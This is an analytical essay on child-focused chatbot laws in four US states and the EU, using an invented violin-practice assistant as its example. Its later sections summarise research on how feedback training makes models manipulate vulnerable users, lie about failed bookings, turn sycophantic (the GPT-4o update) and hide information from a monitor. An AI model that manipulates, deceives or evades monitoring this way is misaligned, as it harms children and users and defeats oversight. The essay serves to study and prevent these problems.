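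A court might not count a rare mistake as a violation, because the law forbids providing a "design feature" that generates the listed outputs, and a mistake that nobody built in isn't obviously a feature. But the phrase "at any point" suggests that a pattern isn't necessary. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Future of Privacy Forum considers it uncertain whether a single unexpected output could make an operator liable. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the law's enforcement section, so much will depend on which mistakes that office chooses to pursue.

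### The twelve-hour rule

New York's memory rule limits the use of information, not its storage. An assistant may keep a record of what a child said on Monday, but in a new session on Tuesday it may not use anything in that record about her health, her well-being or "matters personal to the user". The law doesn't define a session, so even closing the app and reopening it ten minutes later might start a new one.

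The reminder mentions the concert, which the girl chose as her own goal, and the bar she keeps getting wrong. It isn't clear that either is a personal matter. A child's ambition to play in front of an audience is at least as personal as much of what children tell chatbots. But the word "personal" presumably excludes some facts about a child, since legislators could have left it out if they wanted to cover them all. Her mistake in the bar is a good candidate for exclusion, since it resembles a note in a teacher's lesson plan.

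On that reading, a cautious company would send "Start with the hard bar?" and leave out the concert. The law would then have removed the best part of the message, the girl's own reason for practising. The assistant could get around the problem by asking her at the start of each session what she is practising for. It could also get the concert date from her mother, because the rule covers only information "acquired from the user". Oddly, citing a goal her mother typed in would then carry less legal risk than citing one the girl chose and mentioned herself.

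The same phrase causes trouble when a device observes a child. If a microphone in her room records her crying, the recording comes from her, since the law doesn't require her to disclose the information on purpose. If the microphone picks up her mother telling a neighbour that the girl has been low, the information comes from her mother, so the rule probably doesn't apply.

An inference such as "she gives in on Sundays" is harder to classify. The company could argue that it produced the inference itself and didn't acquire it from anyone, but that argument seems weak because software that uses the inference also uses the earlier reactions behind it. The company could more plausibly argue that the reactions aren't personal, since a table of the times at which a girl picked up her violin looks like a practice log and doesn't record her mood. Whether the timed prompt breaks the rule therefore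 depends on whether "personal" describes the raw times or what they reveal about her. The second reading fits the rule's aim better, and the attorney general can adopt it by regulation.

Even on the broad reading, the rule doesn't stop an assistant from detecting that a child is tired or sad and using that within the same session. The chatbot in the virtual-reality experiment used only signals from the current conversation, so a twelve-hour limit would not have affected it.

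### Washington and Oregon: why the company does it

Washington's law requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets out the enacted text, which gives eight examples:

- prompting a child to return for emotional support or companionship
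- excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romance
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the child wants to leave
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging the child to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
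- asking for gifts or purchases as though the relationship depended on them.

The sad goodbye matches the fourth example almost word for word. Whether the praise is lawful depends on its purpose. If a designer wrote "You're incredible" because children seem to like it, the message may be lawful. If the company tested several versions and kept the one that led to the longest sessions, the message looks much more like praise designed to prolong use. The girl would see the same words in both cases, so her family would need the company's test results to know whether the company had broken the law.

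Washington's law applies only to techniques that involve an emotional relationship, so it does little to restrict other kinds of pressure. Hearing "Lena has already practised today" may frighten the girl into picking up the violin, but it doesn't make her feel closer to the assistant. With the timed prompt, the assistant asks her to return to her practice, not to come back for companionship.

Legislators also narrowed the exemption for education. The House-passed version, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), exempted operators of chatbots used specifically for educational purposes. The enacted law exempts only narrow tools for school or instructional settings that serve specific curriculum goals and don't offer open-ended companionship. A violin tutor that also chats about the girl's weekend would probably not be exempt.

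Of the five laws, only Oregon's comes close to naming rewards like the star. Mayer Brown's law firm update *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) quotes the provision, which requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent "a system of rewards or affirmations", on a variable schedule "or otherwise", whose purpose is to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time a child spends with the companion. A sticker for each practice session is a system of rewards meant to reinforce practising, and the law, read literally, doesn't require that the behaviour be bad for the child.

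This is less strange because the law covers only systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. It does not cover software that operates solely for education. An app that only teaches the violin could therefore keep giving stickers, but a companion that also encouraged practice could not. The distinction makes some sense because a reward from an artificial friend can also reward the child for spending time with it.

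Legislators could have written a narrower rule. An earlier New York bill, A6767, targeted rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals, according to ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025). ITIF, a technology policy think tank, generally opposes such bills, but it accepts that gambling-like features such as loot boxes and tokens take advantage of children who don't understand what is happening. A sticker that a child gets after every practice session doesn't resemble gambling in this way, because the reward is predictable.

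### California's default settings

California enacted SB 1119 in September 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. The text published by CalMatters (2026) lists fourteen companion chatbot behaviours that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent with children. These include claiming to be capable of emotion, discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, claiming a special understanding of the child based on their relationship, and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The list also covers "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Unlike New York's rule, this wording clearly leaves room for strong praise after a strong performance, such as "That was the best you've played that bar", if it is true.

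The larger change is in the default settings. Push notifications must be off by default, and so must *persistent conversational memory*, which the law defines as using earlier conversations in later ones. The default time limits are one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. OpenAI currently leaves saved memories on by default when a parent links a teenager's account. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, OpenAI would have to change that default for under-16s in California.

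The definition of memory excludes information necessary to keep the child safe, identify the user or apply preferences, including "educational settings". If the girl entered the concert date in a practice plan, the assistant could probably mention it when she next opened the app. It could not bring up the concert just because she had talked about it last week, unless her mother had switched memory on.

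The law treats 16- and 17-year-olds differently. If a user of this age chooses to resume an old conversation, storing it doesn't count as persistent memory unless the company uses it to build a "durable profile" of her. The law also appears to allow memory to be on by default at this age if the operator has effective controls, such as ones that stop the chatbot from recalling earlier talk about risky topics. The drafting is awkward because the same provision starts by requiring memory to be off for every child. The phrase "durable profile" comes closer to describing a child model than anything in the other state laws.

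Turning notifications off stops both the reminder and the timed prompt, as long as both arrive as push notifications. Because the law regulates the channel, no one has to determine why a message came on Sunday. But a mother who wants her daughter to get practice reminders will turn notifications on, and she may not know that the software chose Sunday evening because the girl is easiest to persuade then.

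Another provision may help there by limiting an operator's use of a child's personal information to what is necessary to provide a service the child has requested, protect safety or comply with the law. Reminding the girl to practise doesn't require a record of her weak moments, so a prosecutor could argue that the timed prompt is unlawful even with a parent's permission. The company would reply that choosing effective times is part of the service. The penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm from a breach of the conduct or default rules can also sue.

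### The European Union's harm threshold

The EU's AI Act is less specific about outputs and closer to the philosophers' definitions. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if those techniques meet four conditions. They must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. They must do so by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. They must lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

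Article 5(1)(b) is easier to apply to children. It prohibits exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't require proof that the system deceived the child or that she was unaware of the technique. Under both provisions an effect is enough, so a company can break the law without intending to distort anyone's behaviour.

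The timed prompt meets much of this test. The 11-year-old girl agrees to most Sunday requests and refuses most others, so the timing probably changes her decision on most Sundays. It also exploits a weakness, although the company could argue that the weakness isn't due to her age, because adults have bad Sundays too. But the prompt leads her to practise the violin, which is not a significant harm. In the Google DeepMind researchers' terms, Article 5 requires outcome harm, not just process harm.

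The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give examples involving children, and in each the harm is serious. One is a toy that offers digital rewards and praise for increasingly dangerous challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another is a game that studies each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable, personalised rewards to encourage compulsive play that disrupts sleep, schoolwork and friendships. The game shows how an ordinary product might reach the threshold. According to the Act's recitals, harm can accumulate over time, so a year of sad goodbyes that regularly kept a child up late could qualify even if no single goodbye did.

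This threshold protects harmless persuasion better than New York's list does, and it does not prohibit the rare awkward reply. However, a parent whose daughter has been manipulated into doing something good for her has no claim under Article 5. In many other cases, harm would be difficult to prove because a child's tiredness and anxiety may have several causes.

Britain's Children's Code, which sets out how data protection law applies to online services that children are likely to use, has been in full effect since September 2021. Under the code, services should not nudge children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings, but they may nudge them towards healthy behaviour, for instance by offering a pause button. The code's section on harmful uses of data is more relevant to goodbyes. It advises services to be neutral when offering the option to continue, without suggesting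 that children will miss out if they stop. The hint "I want to say one more thing", which kept adults chatting longest in the companion-app experiment, implies that the user will miss something by leaving.

The EU may add rules on addictive and manipulative design through its planned Digital Fairness Act. The Commission consulted the public on it in 2025 and planned a proposal for late 2026, which the European Parliament and the member states would then have to approve. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. The draft required a guardian's consent before a minor uses a chatbot for emotional companionship and a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also banned obstructing users who want to leave.

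### Six messages under five laws

The verdicts below are inferences, since the American laws haven't taken effect and none of them addresses this specific case. The verdicts assume that each law covers the assistant, that the girl talked about the concert and Lena in earlier sessions, and that no parent has changed California's default settings. "Yes" means that the message is unlawful or that the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent it.

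| Message | New York | Washington | Oregon | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reminder | Perhaps, because of memory | No | No | Blocked by default | No |
| The star | No | No | Probably | No | Only with significant harm |
| The praise | Yes | Depends on purpose | Probably | Yes | Only with significant harm |
| The comparison | Probably, because of memory | No | No | Blocked by default | Only with significant harm |
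| The sad goodbye | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with significant harm |
| The timed prompt | Perhaps, because of memory | No | No | Blocked by default | Only with significant harm |

All four states prohibit chatbots from acting sad when a child says goodbye. This behavior is easy to describe in a statute, legislators had heard of chatbots that do it, and children would probably lose little without it.

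Eight of the philosophers' definitions plainly counted the comparison with Lena as manipulation, but none of the state lists mentions frightening a child or comparing her with a friend. New York's law covers the message only because it uses personal information from an earlier session. If the girl had complained about Lena ten minutes earlier in the same session, the law would probably have allowed the assistant to use the comparison while she still felt the dread.

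New York's and California's laws also make it hard to allow the reminder while stopping the timed prompt. The two use different information for different purposes, but a rule about memory or notifications applies to both. A more precise rule would prohibit a system from using what it knows about a child to choose moments or fears that weaken her judgement, but allow it to use goals she has stated. Violations of that rule would be harder to prove, because an investigator can see that a notification arrived but needs the company's records to learn why it arrived on Sunday.

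Legislators have understandably concentrated on friendship, romance and loneliness. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, the New York bill's Assembly sponsor, argued for it by citing Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT. A rule against simulated affection responds to such a case more directly than a rule about Sunday evenings would.

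### The dispute over vague wording and lost benefits

Supporters of New York's law argue that the products' design causes the harm. The sponsor's memo, as Brinsa summarises it, describes chatbots that act sad when young users leave, using guilt to keep them talking. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) defends a bill, written with the state's attorney general, Letitia James, that targets the use of personification, emotional engagement and user data to simulate companionship. The measure passed the Assembly unanimously, and Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, called it the strongest law of its kind in the country.

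Industry groups object mostly to its breadth. *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo from the Business Council, a New York employers' group, warned that an earlier version of the bill would deprive minors of important educational technology. The group also noted that the state's 2025 law on AI companions had been in force for less than six months. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says the enacted law could force companies to restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants, according to Brinsa.

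This objection is stronger in New York than in Oregon because of the scope of New York's law. A maths tutor built on a language model gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so the law covers it, with no exception for education. The law still allows tutoring, but it bans features such as flattery and simulated feelings, and a tutor can explain fractions without either. The restrictions on memory and on acknowledging feelings are the most likely to make a tutor worse.

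Brinsa reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum that shows the difficulty. A child tells a chatbot that she has a peanut allergy. The next day she asks about a candy bar that contains peanuts, and the law may bar the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn her. It could still tell her that the bar contains peanuts, or ask whether she has any allergies, but a 6-year-old may not make the connection herself.

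This seems to be a clear defect that legislators could easily fix. California's exception for information necessary to ensure a child's safety would probably allow the warning. New York could adopt a similar exception without letting an assistant use a child's fear of falling behind her friend.

In the other example Brinsa reports, a child confides in a chatbot and it replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." It isn't clear whether such a reply is harmless encouragement or banned flattery. It also poses a problem under New York's law because it suggests that the chatbot feels pride. If the child had just admitted that an older boy was threatening her, warmth could matter a great deal, and a company shouldn't have to wonder whether kindness is illegal. But a chatbot can be kind without claiming an emotion. It could tell her that the threats aren't her fault and help her decide which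 adult to talk to. Children may like that reply less, but it would probably help them about as much.

Vague wording can also make companies cautious about things that no legislator meant to ban. Gluck told ABC News that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In her comparison of the earlier laws, she writes that Washington's rule against discouraging breaks could cover many patterns of engagement. In its testimony *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, called for objective, testable requirements based on concrete product features.

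Asking for laws to name concrete features is reasonable, but it would not always lead to better rules. A notification is a concrete feature, yet California's rule about notifications doesn't distinguish helpful reminders from exploitative ones. "Excessive praise" is vague, but a parent who reads a hundred of the assistant's messages will often recognize it. Legislators use vague terms partly because a company could easily work around a list of forbidden sentences. Regulations with worked examples, like those in the Commission's guidelines, would give companies clearer notice without requiring the statute to list every case.

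How strictly a law words a company's duty matters as much as which practices it lists. Washington and California require "reasonable measures", so a company that tests carefully has a defence when its chatbot makes a rare mistake. New York's text offers no such defence. Brinsa regards the lack of one as the New York law's most significant feature, because a regulator can learn little from a company's policy against flattering children about what its chatbot told a particular child. The argument has force, but it applies better to a chatbot telling a child to keep secrets from her parents than to one calling her decent scale practice "amazing". A law could reasonably hold companies strictly responsible for encouraging secrecy and require only reasonable measures against exaggerated praise.

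Tech:NYC says the vague language in New York's law raises problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Gluck sees similar concerns in Oregon's limits on simulated emotional dependence. Judges would have to decide how far a chatbot's output is protected speech and whether protecting children justifies the restriction. Under the New York, Washington and California laws, if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force, so the ban on sad goodbyes could survive even if the ban on flattery did not.

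A company that considers the rules too risky can also stop serving minors. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill that would have allowed companion chatbots for minors only if they were not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, he vetoed it because he feared that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on such products for children. New York's list is easier to comply with, but a small company with one violin app and no lawyers might still decide to sell only to adults. The girl would then lose both the sad goodbye and the reminder, unless she gave a false age and used the adult version.

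## How training can produce manipulation, and how to train against it

A company that continues to serve children has to train an assistant that complies with these laws, and common training methods can make that harder. An assistant can learn the sad goodbye even if nobody at the company asked for it, wrote an example of it or would approve of it.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

Language models acquire much of their conversational style through *reinforcement learning*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The model writes replies to a prompt, the company rates them using *reward signals*, and training makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals can include correctness, safety and whether users like the reply.

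Suppose a company uses only one signal, which is whether a child is still chatting a minute after saying goodbye. With invented numbers, training could go like this:

1. The model's replies vary by chance. Of 1,000 replies to a goodbye, 980 are neutral and 20 sound a little sad, as people's goodbyes sometimes do in the text the model learned from.
2. Children stay after 98 of the neutral replies (10%) and 8 of the sad ones (40%).
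3. Training makes replies like the successful ones more likely, so sad replies become more common.
4. The next 1,000 replies include more sad ones, and some are sadder than before. If those keep even more children in the chat, training favours them in turn.
5. If the model's input includes notes about each child, it can learn to sound sad with the children on whom sadness works and cheerful with the rest.

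The signal records that a child stayed, but not whether she stayed out of enjoyment or guilt. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns a high score through behaviour its designers wouldn't want. Asking children to rate the replies doesn't solve the problem, because they may give a thumbs up to flattery, or to a claim about Lena that they don't know is false.

### Simulated users and the vulnerable 2%

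In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this process on simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their settings. A second language model played the users and gave thumbs up or thumbs down. They trained the first model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated these steps.

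Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A chatbot acting as a therapist encouraged users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal. When its booking tool returned an error, a booking assistant claimed that it had booked the trip, or raised doubts about the trip so that the user would drop it. In other conversations, the model left out the risks of something a user was considering, or agreed with extreme political views.

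In those runs, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for therapy because many people would rather hear a difficult truth. The researchers therefore had most of the therapy users give sensible ratings, while as few as 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The background notes suggested that these few were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. This happened even when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible.

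An assistant with a child model could learn to do the same. Companies also train models on ratings from paid staff, who make mistakes too. But those models usually have no information about the person rating them, so they can learn only tricks that work on people in general. An assistant that is given notes on a girl's fears and scored on her reactions has plenty of information about her.

Williams and colleagues then tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, which did little to stop the harmful therapy replies, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The second was to have another language model screen the training data and remove conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy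 and political settings, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. A filter that removed "I'll be lonely if you stop now" might still leave "You're leaving already?" for the model to learn from.

Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often showed no change in the harmful models. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores matched those from before training. Mixing in safety examples improved the scores but left much of the harmful behaviour in place. When the researchers let a model write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. An assistant's explanation of why it mentioned Lena may therefore be poor evidence of whether it was manipulating the child.

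The experiment had no real users, let alone children, and the researchers picked settings in which they expected trouble. It shows that training on approval can produce manipulation, but not how often this happens in products. The models were small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters. But the manipulation comes from the score used in training, not the size of the model, and Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make it more effective.

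### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

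The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happens generally.

OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal used in training. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update anyway.

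This case shows that training on approval can go wrong in a major product even when the company employs people to look for problems. It doesn't show that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable users, as the model in the experiment did. The explanation of what went wrong also comes from OpenAI itself.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to hold back a model that behaves badly, even if its usage figures look good. In December 2025 it published principles for users under 18 and was starting to use software that estimates a user's age. ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions. But OpenAI did not promise to stop training on user feedback, which it said is often useful.

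### Whose wants score the result?

A better signal might measure whether the assistant gives the girl what she wants, but an assistant can change what she wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

Take 28 days of practice, numbered 0 to 27. Let θₜ stand for the girl's state of mind on day t, including her wants, beliefs and emotions, and let aₜ be what the assistant does that day. R(θ, a) is the score that a girl in state θ would give to action a. (The full version also includes her outside circumstances.) Standard training methods assume that θ never changes. If it does change, the designer has to choose which θ does the scoring. Adding up her daily ratings, for example, gives

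R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + … + R(θ₂₇, a₂₇).

Adding up the ratings a child gives at each moment looks fair, but it can reward the assistant for changing her. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would score the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each later one +100. After three theories the total is +100, so a system rewarded for the total will convert him.

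Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose, restated here for the violinist.

| What scores the assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Her wants on each day | Rewards giving her wants that are easier to satisfy |
| Her wants at the end | Rewards any change that she ends up approving of |
| Her wants at the start | Holds her to old goals, and may still change her in pursuing them |
| The wants she would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping her develop better ones |
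| Her wants on each day, if they develop exactly as they would have without the assistant | May permit almost nothing |
| Her reaction to the next action only | Still rewards quick tricks, and makes the assistant less capable |
| One set of wants that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of wants she could come to have, none of which may rate the assistant worse than having none | May permit only doing nothing |

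The second row is the mathematical version of the case where the girl is glad of how her assistant treated her, whichever assistant she had. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual practice of having people rate finished replies comes close to the rule in this row. The rule in the last row, which seems safest, forbids even the reminder if the girl could turn into someone who resents every minute of practice, because by that girl's standards the reminder leaves her worse off than having no assistant would.

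A system meant to teach can't avoid all influence. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best behaviour will work in every case, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without one. The difficulty also grows with time. The girl probably wants much the same thing throughout the nine days before a concert, so the choice of row makes little difference then, but it could make a large difference for an assistant that stays with her from age 8 to 16.

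### Practice minutes over 28 and 56 days

In this invented example, one assistant supports the girl with reasons and choices, and the other makes her feel guilty. The company removes each assistant after 28 days. Even if everyone agrees that she should practise, how the two assistants compare depends on when the company stops counting her practice.

| | Support | Guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day with the assistant | 20 | 30 |
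| Minutes a day after its removal | 20 | 5 |
| Total after 28 days with it | 560 | 840 |
| Total after 28 further days without it | 1,120 | 980 |

A company that trains on the first 28 days will teach its assistant to use guilt. After the assistant is removed, the total for support grows by 15 minutes a day more than the total for guilt and passes it on the 19th day, so a two-week follow-up would still favour guilt. If the company never removes the assistant, the total for guilt stays higher, at 1,680 minutes compared with 1,120 after 56 days.

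Carroll and colleagues describe a similar effect in video recommendations. Clickbait gets clicks today but lowers people's trust later, and a system that counts only the next click doesn't account for that loss. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored training over longer periods. But a longer period also gives a system time to carry out plans with many steps and to benefit from having changed someone, as in Bob's case, where the reward for converting him came only at the third step.

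### Scoring what happens after withdrawal

A company could reward the assistant for what children do after its prompts stop. It could switch off the prompts for some children after a month and use only their practice in the following month as the reward. In the example, support would then lead by 560 minutes to 140, and training would favour messages whose effects last.

The remedy depends on guilt fading, which may not happen. Students in Assor, Roth and Deci's study described a lasting feeling of compulsion from their parents' conditional affection. If the girl still practised for 15 minutes a day out of guilt after the removal, the 56-day total would be 1,260 minutes for guilt and 1,120 for support. Support would still have the higher total if only the second month counted, unless guilt kept her practising for more than 20 minutes a day. An assistant trained this way might learn to cause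 lasting guilt. The company would also have to find out whether she still likes playing, and the assistant may have influenced her answer too.

The scores would also be slow and scarce. Each takes 56 days, compared with seconds for a thumbs rating, and requires taking a possibly useful assistant away from a child. She may practise less because the concert is over or the holidays have begun, so the company needs a comparison group to isolate the effect of the messages.

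### Removing the incentive to work through feelings

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and deliberate influence can easily harm it. Their example is a person's political beliefs, and a child's fears would also qualify. They train the system so that it gains nothing by changing the delicate part, so designers don't have to specify how afraid a child should be.

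The method gives an action credit only for the effects it would have had if the delicate part had developed as it would have without the action. Suppose the girl would practise for 20 minutes without any message and for 30 after "Lena has already practised today", only because the message increases her dread. With her dread held at its usual level, she would still practise for 20 minutes, so the message about Lena earns no credit. The reminder raises her practice to 25 minutes by pointing her to the hard bar. That effect doesn't depend on dread, so the reminder earns credit for all five extra minutes.

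In Farquhar and colleagues' toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but someone standing beside a river blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, because the short route earns 10 points and the long one earns 1. An agent trained with their method takes the long route. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route.

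That is a serious gap for the timed prompt, which uses sadness the assistant didn't cause. Even if a method removes the reward for changing her mood, the assistant is still rewarded for exploiting a mood she is already in.

Designers would also have to decide which states count as delicate. If they included her interest in music, and an explanation made her curious, the assistant would get no reward for the extra practice this led to. Designers would also have to estimate how her fears would have developed without the message. Experiments alone can't provide this estimate for effects that take more than one step, so the company would need further assumptions or a simulation of the child.

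Removing the incentive doesn't remove accidental effects either. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated article recommender. Users' preferences changed more slowly, without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still changed because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations had some effect. The method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to do harm. The confidence of an 11-year-old who has just played badly may not be stable in this sense.

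### Approving one step at a time

Some manipulation takes several messages. On Monday the assistant asks who else is playing at the concert, and the girl talks about Lena. On Friday it uses what she said to frighten her into practising. Ordinary reinforcement learning over the whole week can reinforce Monday's question because the girl practised on Friday, so the model can learn to ask friendly questions that uncover fears it can use later.

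*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method that removes this link. It scores each step by its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be later. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must not base the judgement on what happened afterwards. Monday's question might still earn approval as friendly conversation, but it would get no extra credit for the practice she did on Friday out of dread.

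In one of their experiments, a language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one based on the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and then used that tone to decide. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. With MONA, the model didn't learn to signal nationality through tone.

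MONA does not prevent manipulation that fits into one message. An overseer who likes warm language may approve of "I'm so proud of you", and Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot solve sycophancy. It can also reduce performance, because the model won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer fails to see. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended closer monitoring rather than MONA.

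MONA also conflicts with scoring after withdrawal. When the researchers based approval on the outcome of a simulated continuation, the hidden code reappeared. For sycophancy, Liang and colleagues had proposed the opposite approach, showing overseers the simulated consequences of a reply before they rate it. The better choice depends on whether a company worries more about a single flattering reply or a plan that unfolds over weeks. A possible compromise is to study withdrawal in one group of children, use the results to write general guidance for overseers, and keep the outcomes of individual conversations out of training. But if the company rewrote the guidance every week to favour whatever had increased practice, it would be training on outcomes again.

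### Limiting what may shape a message

A company can also restrict which parts of the child model the software that writes and sends messages can use. It could share the girl's stated goal, the hard bar and her reading level, but withhold her fears, her moods, facts about other children and the record of when she has given in. The software would then have no facts with which to compare her to other children. She could also choose the hour for reminders herself, so that the software would not optimise their timing.

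This restriction works against the timed prompt, unlike the path-specific method, because it removes the information instead of the incentive. It is also easier to explain to a parent than a change in the reward. But restricting mood data alone would fail, because the table of sending times contains no moods and still leads the assistant to choose Sunday evening. The company also has to block records that indirectly reveal mood.

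A model can also pass on forbidden information in a permitted form. In the loan experiment, the model conveyed nationality through a summary that never mentioned it. If one model reads everything about the girl and writes a short "practice summary" for another, and training rewards both for minutes practised, the tone of the summary could come to signal how low her mood is. The summarising model should therefore not receive the forbidden notes either. Even then, an assistant can infer her mood from what she types that evening.

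Some knowledge of a child's feelings is useful, because an assistant that can't take account of her distress can't respond by suggesting that she stop for the night or talk to her mother. The restriction could allow that information to affect decisions about safety and rest but not attempts to get her to practice more. But one model may well handle both in the same reply, which would make the separation hard to enforce.

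### Written rules for a model's behaviour

Companies also write down how their models should behave and use the text in training. In *constitutional AI*, for example, a language model judges replies against written principles, and its judgements serve as a reward signal. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls the company's rules for its Claude models a crucial part of training, but says the models may not always follow them.

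*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) defines manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may appeal to emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Under these rules, it could mention the risk of a mistake on stage but not the girl's dread of falling behind Lena. The document also includes a version of the disclosure test. It is a warning sign if Claude wouldn't feel comfortable sharing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out. The timed prompt would probably fail on both counts.

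The document also says that, over long-term use, Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and that it is acceptable for people to rely on it in ways they "would endorse on reflection". The reflection test suits an adult better than an 11-year-old, because the assistant may have helped form the values the child would use to judge that reliance.

Companies that build products on Claude can't override all of this. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that, whatever such a company instructs, Claude should by default refuse to manipulate users psychologically "against their own interests", for instance through false urgency or threats. That wording lets a violin app's developer argue that guilt about practising serves the girl's interests. Claude should still refuse, because the general rule against manipulation has no such exception.

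OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The *Model Spec* (2025) commits OpenAI not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds principles for users aged 13 to 17. The first is to "put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals". The others are to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be open about what they can expect.

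The announcement of these principles lists subjects that need extra care, including self-harm, romantic roleplay, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. These subjects are more urgent than violin practice, but the list gives a designer little help with the comparison or the timed prompt. Anthropic's text is more useful on manipulation, while OpenAI's pays more attention to age. OpenAI has also published teen safety policies for outside developers, but a company making a violin assistant for 11-year-olds would still need its own rules about friends, rewards and when to send reminders.

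The two companies also differ in how explicitly they specify behaviour. Anthropic generally prefers to train for good judgement, because strict rules can fail in unforeseen situations. Its short list of things Claude must never do doesn't include manipulation. Askell and Carlsmith accept that clear rules make violations easier to identify. A clear rule therefore suits the sad goodbye, while praise needs more judgement because it depends on how the girl has just played.

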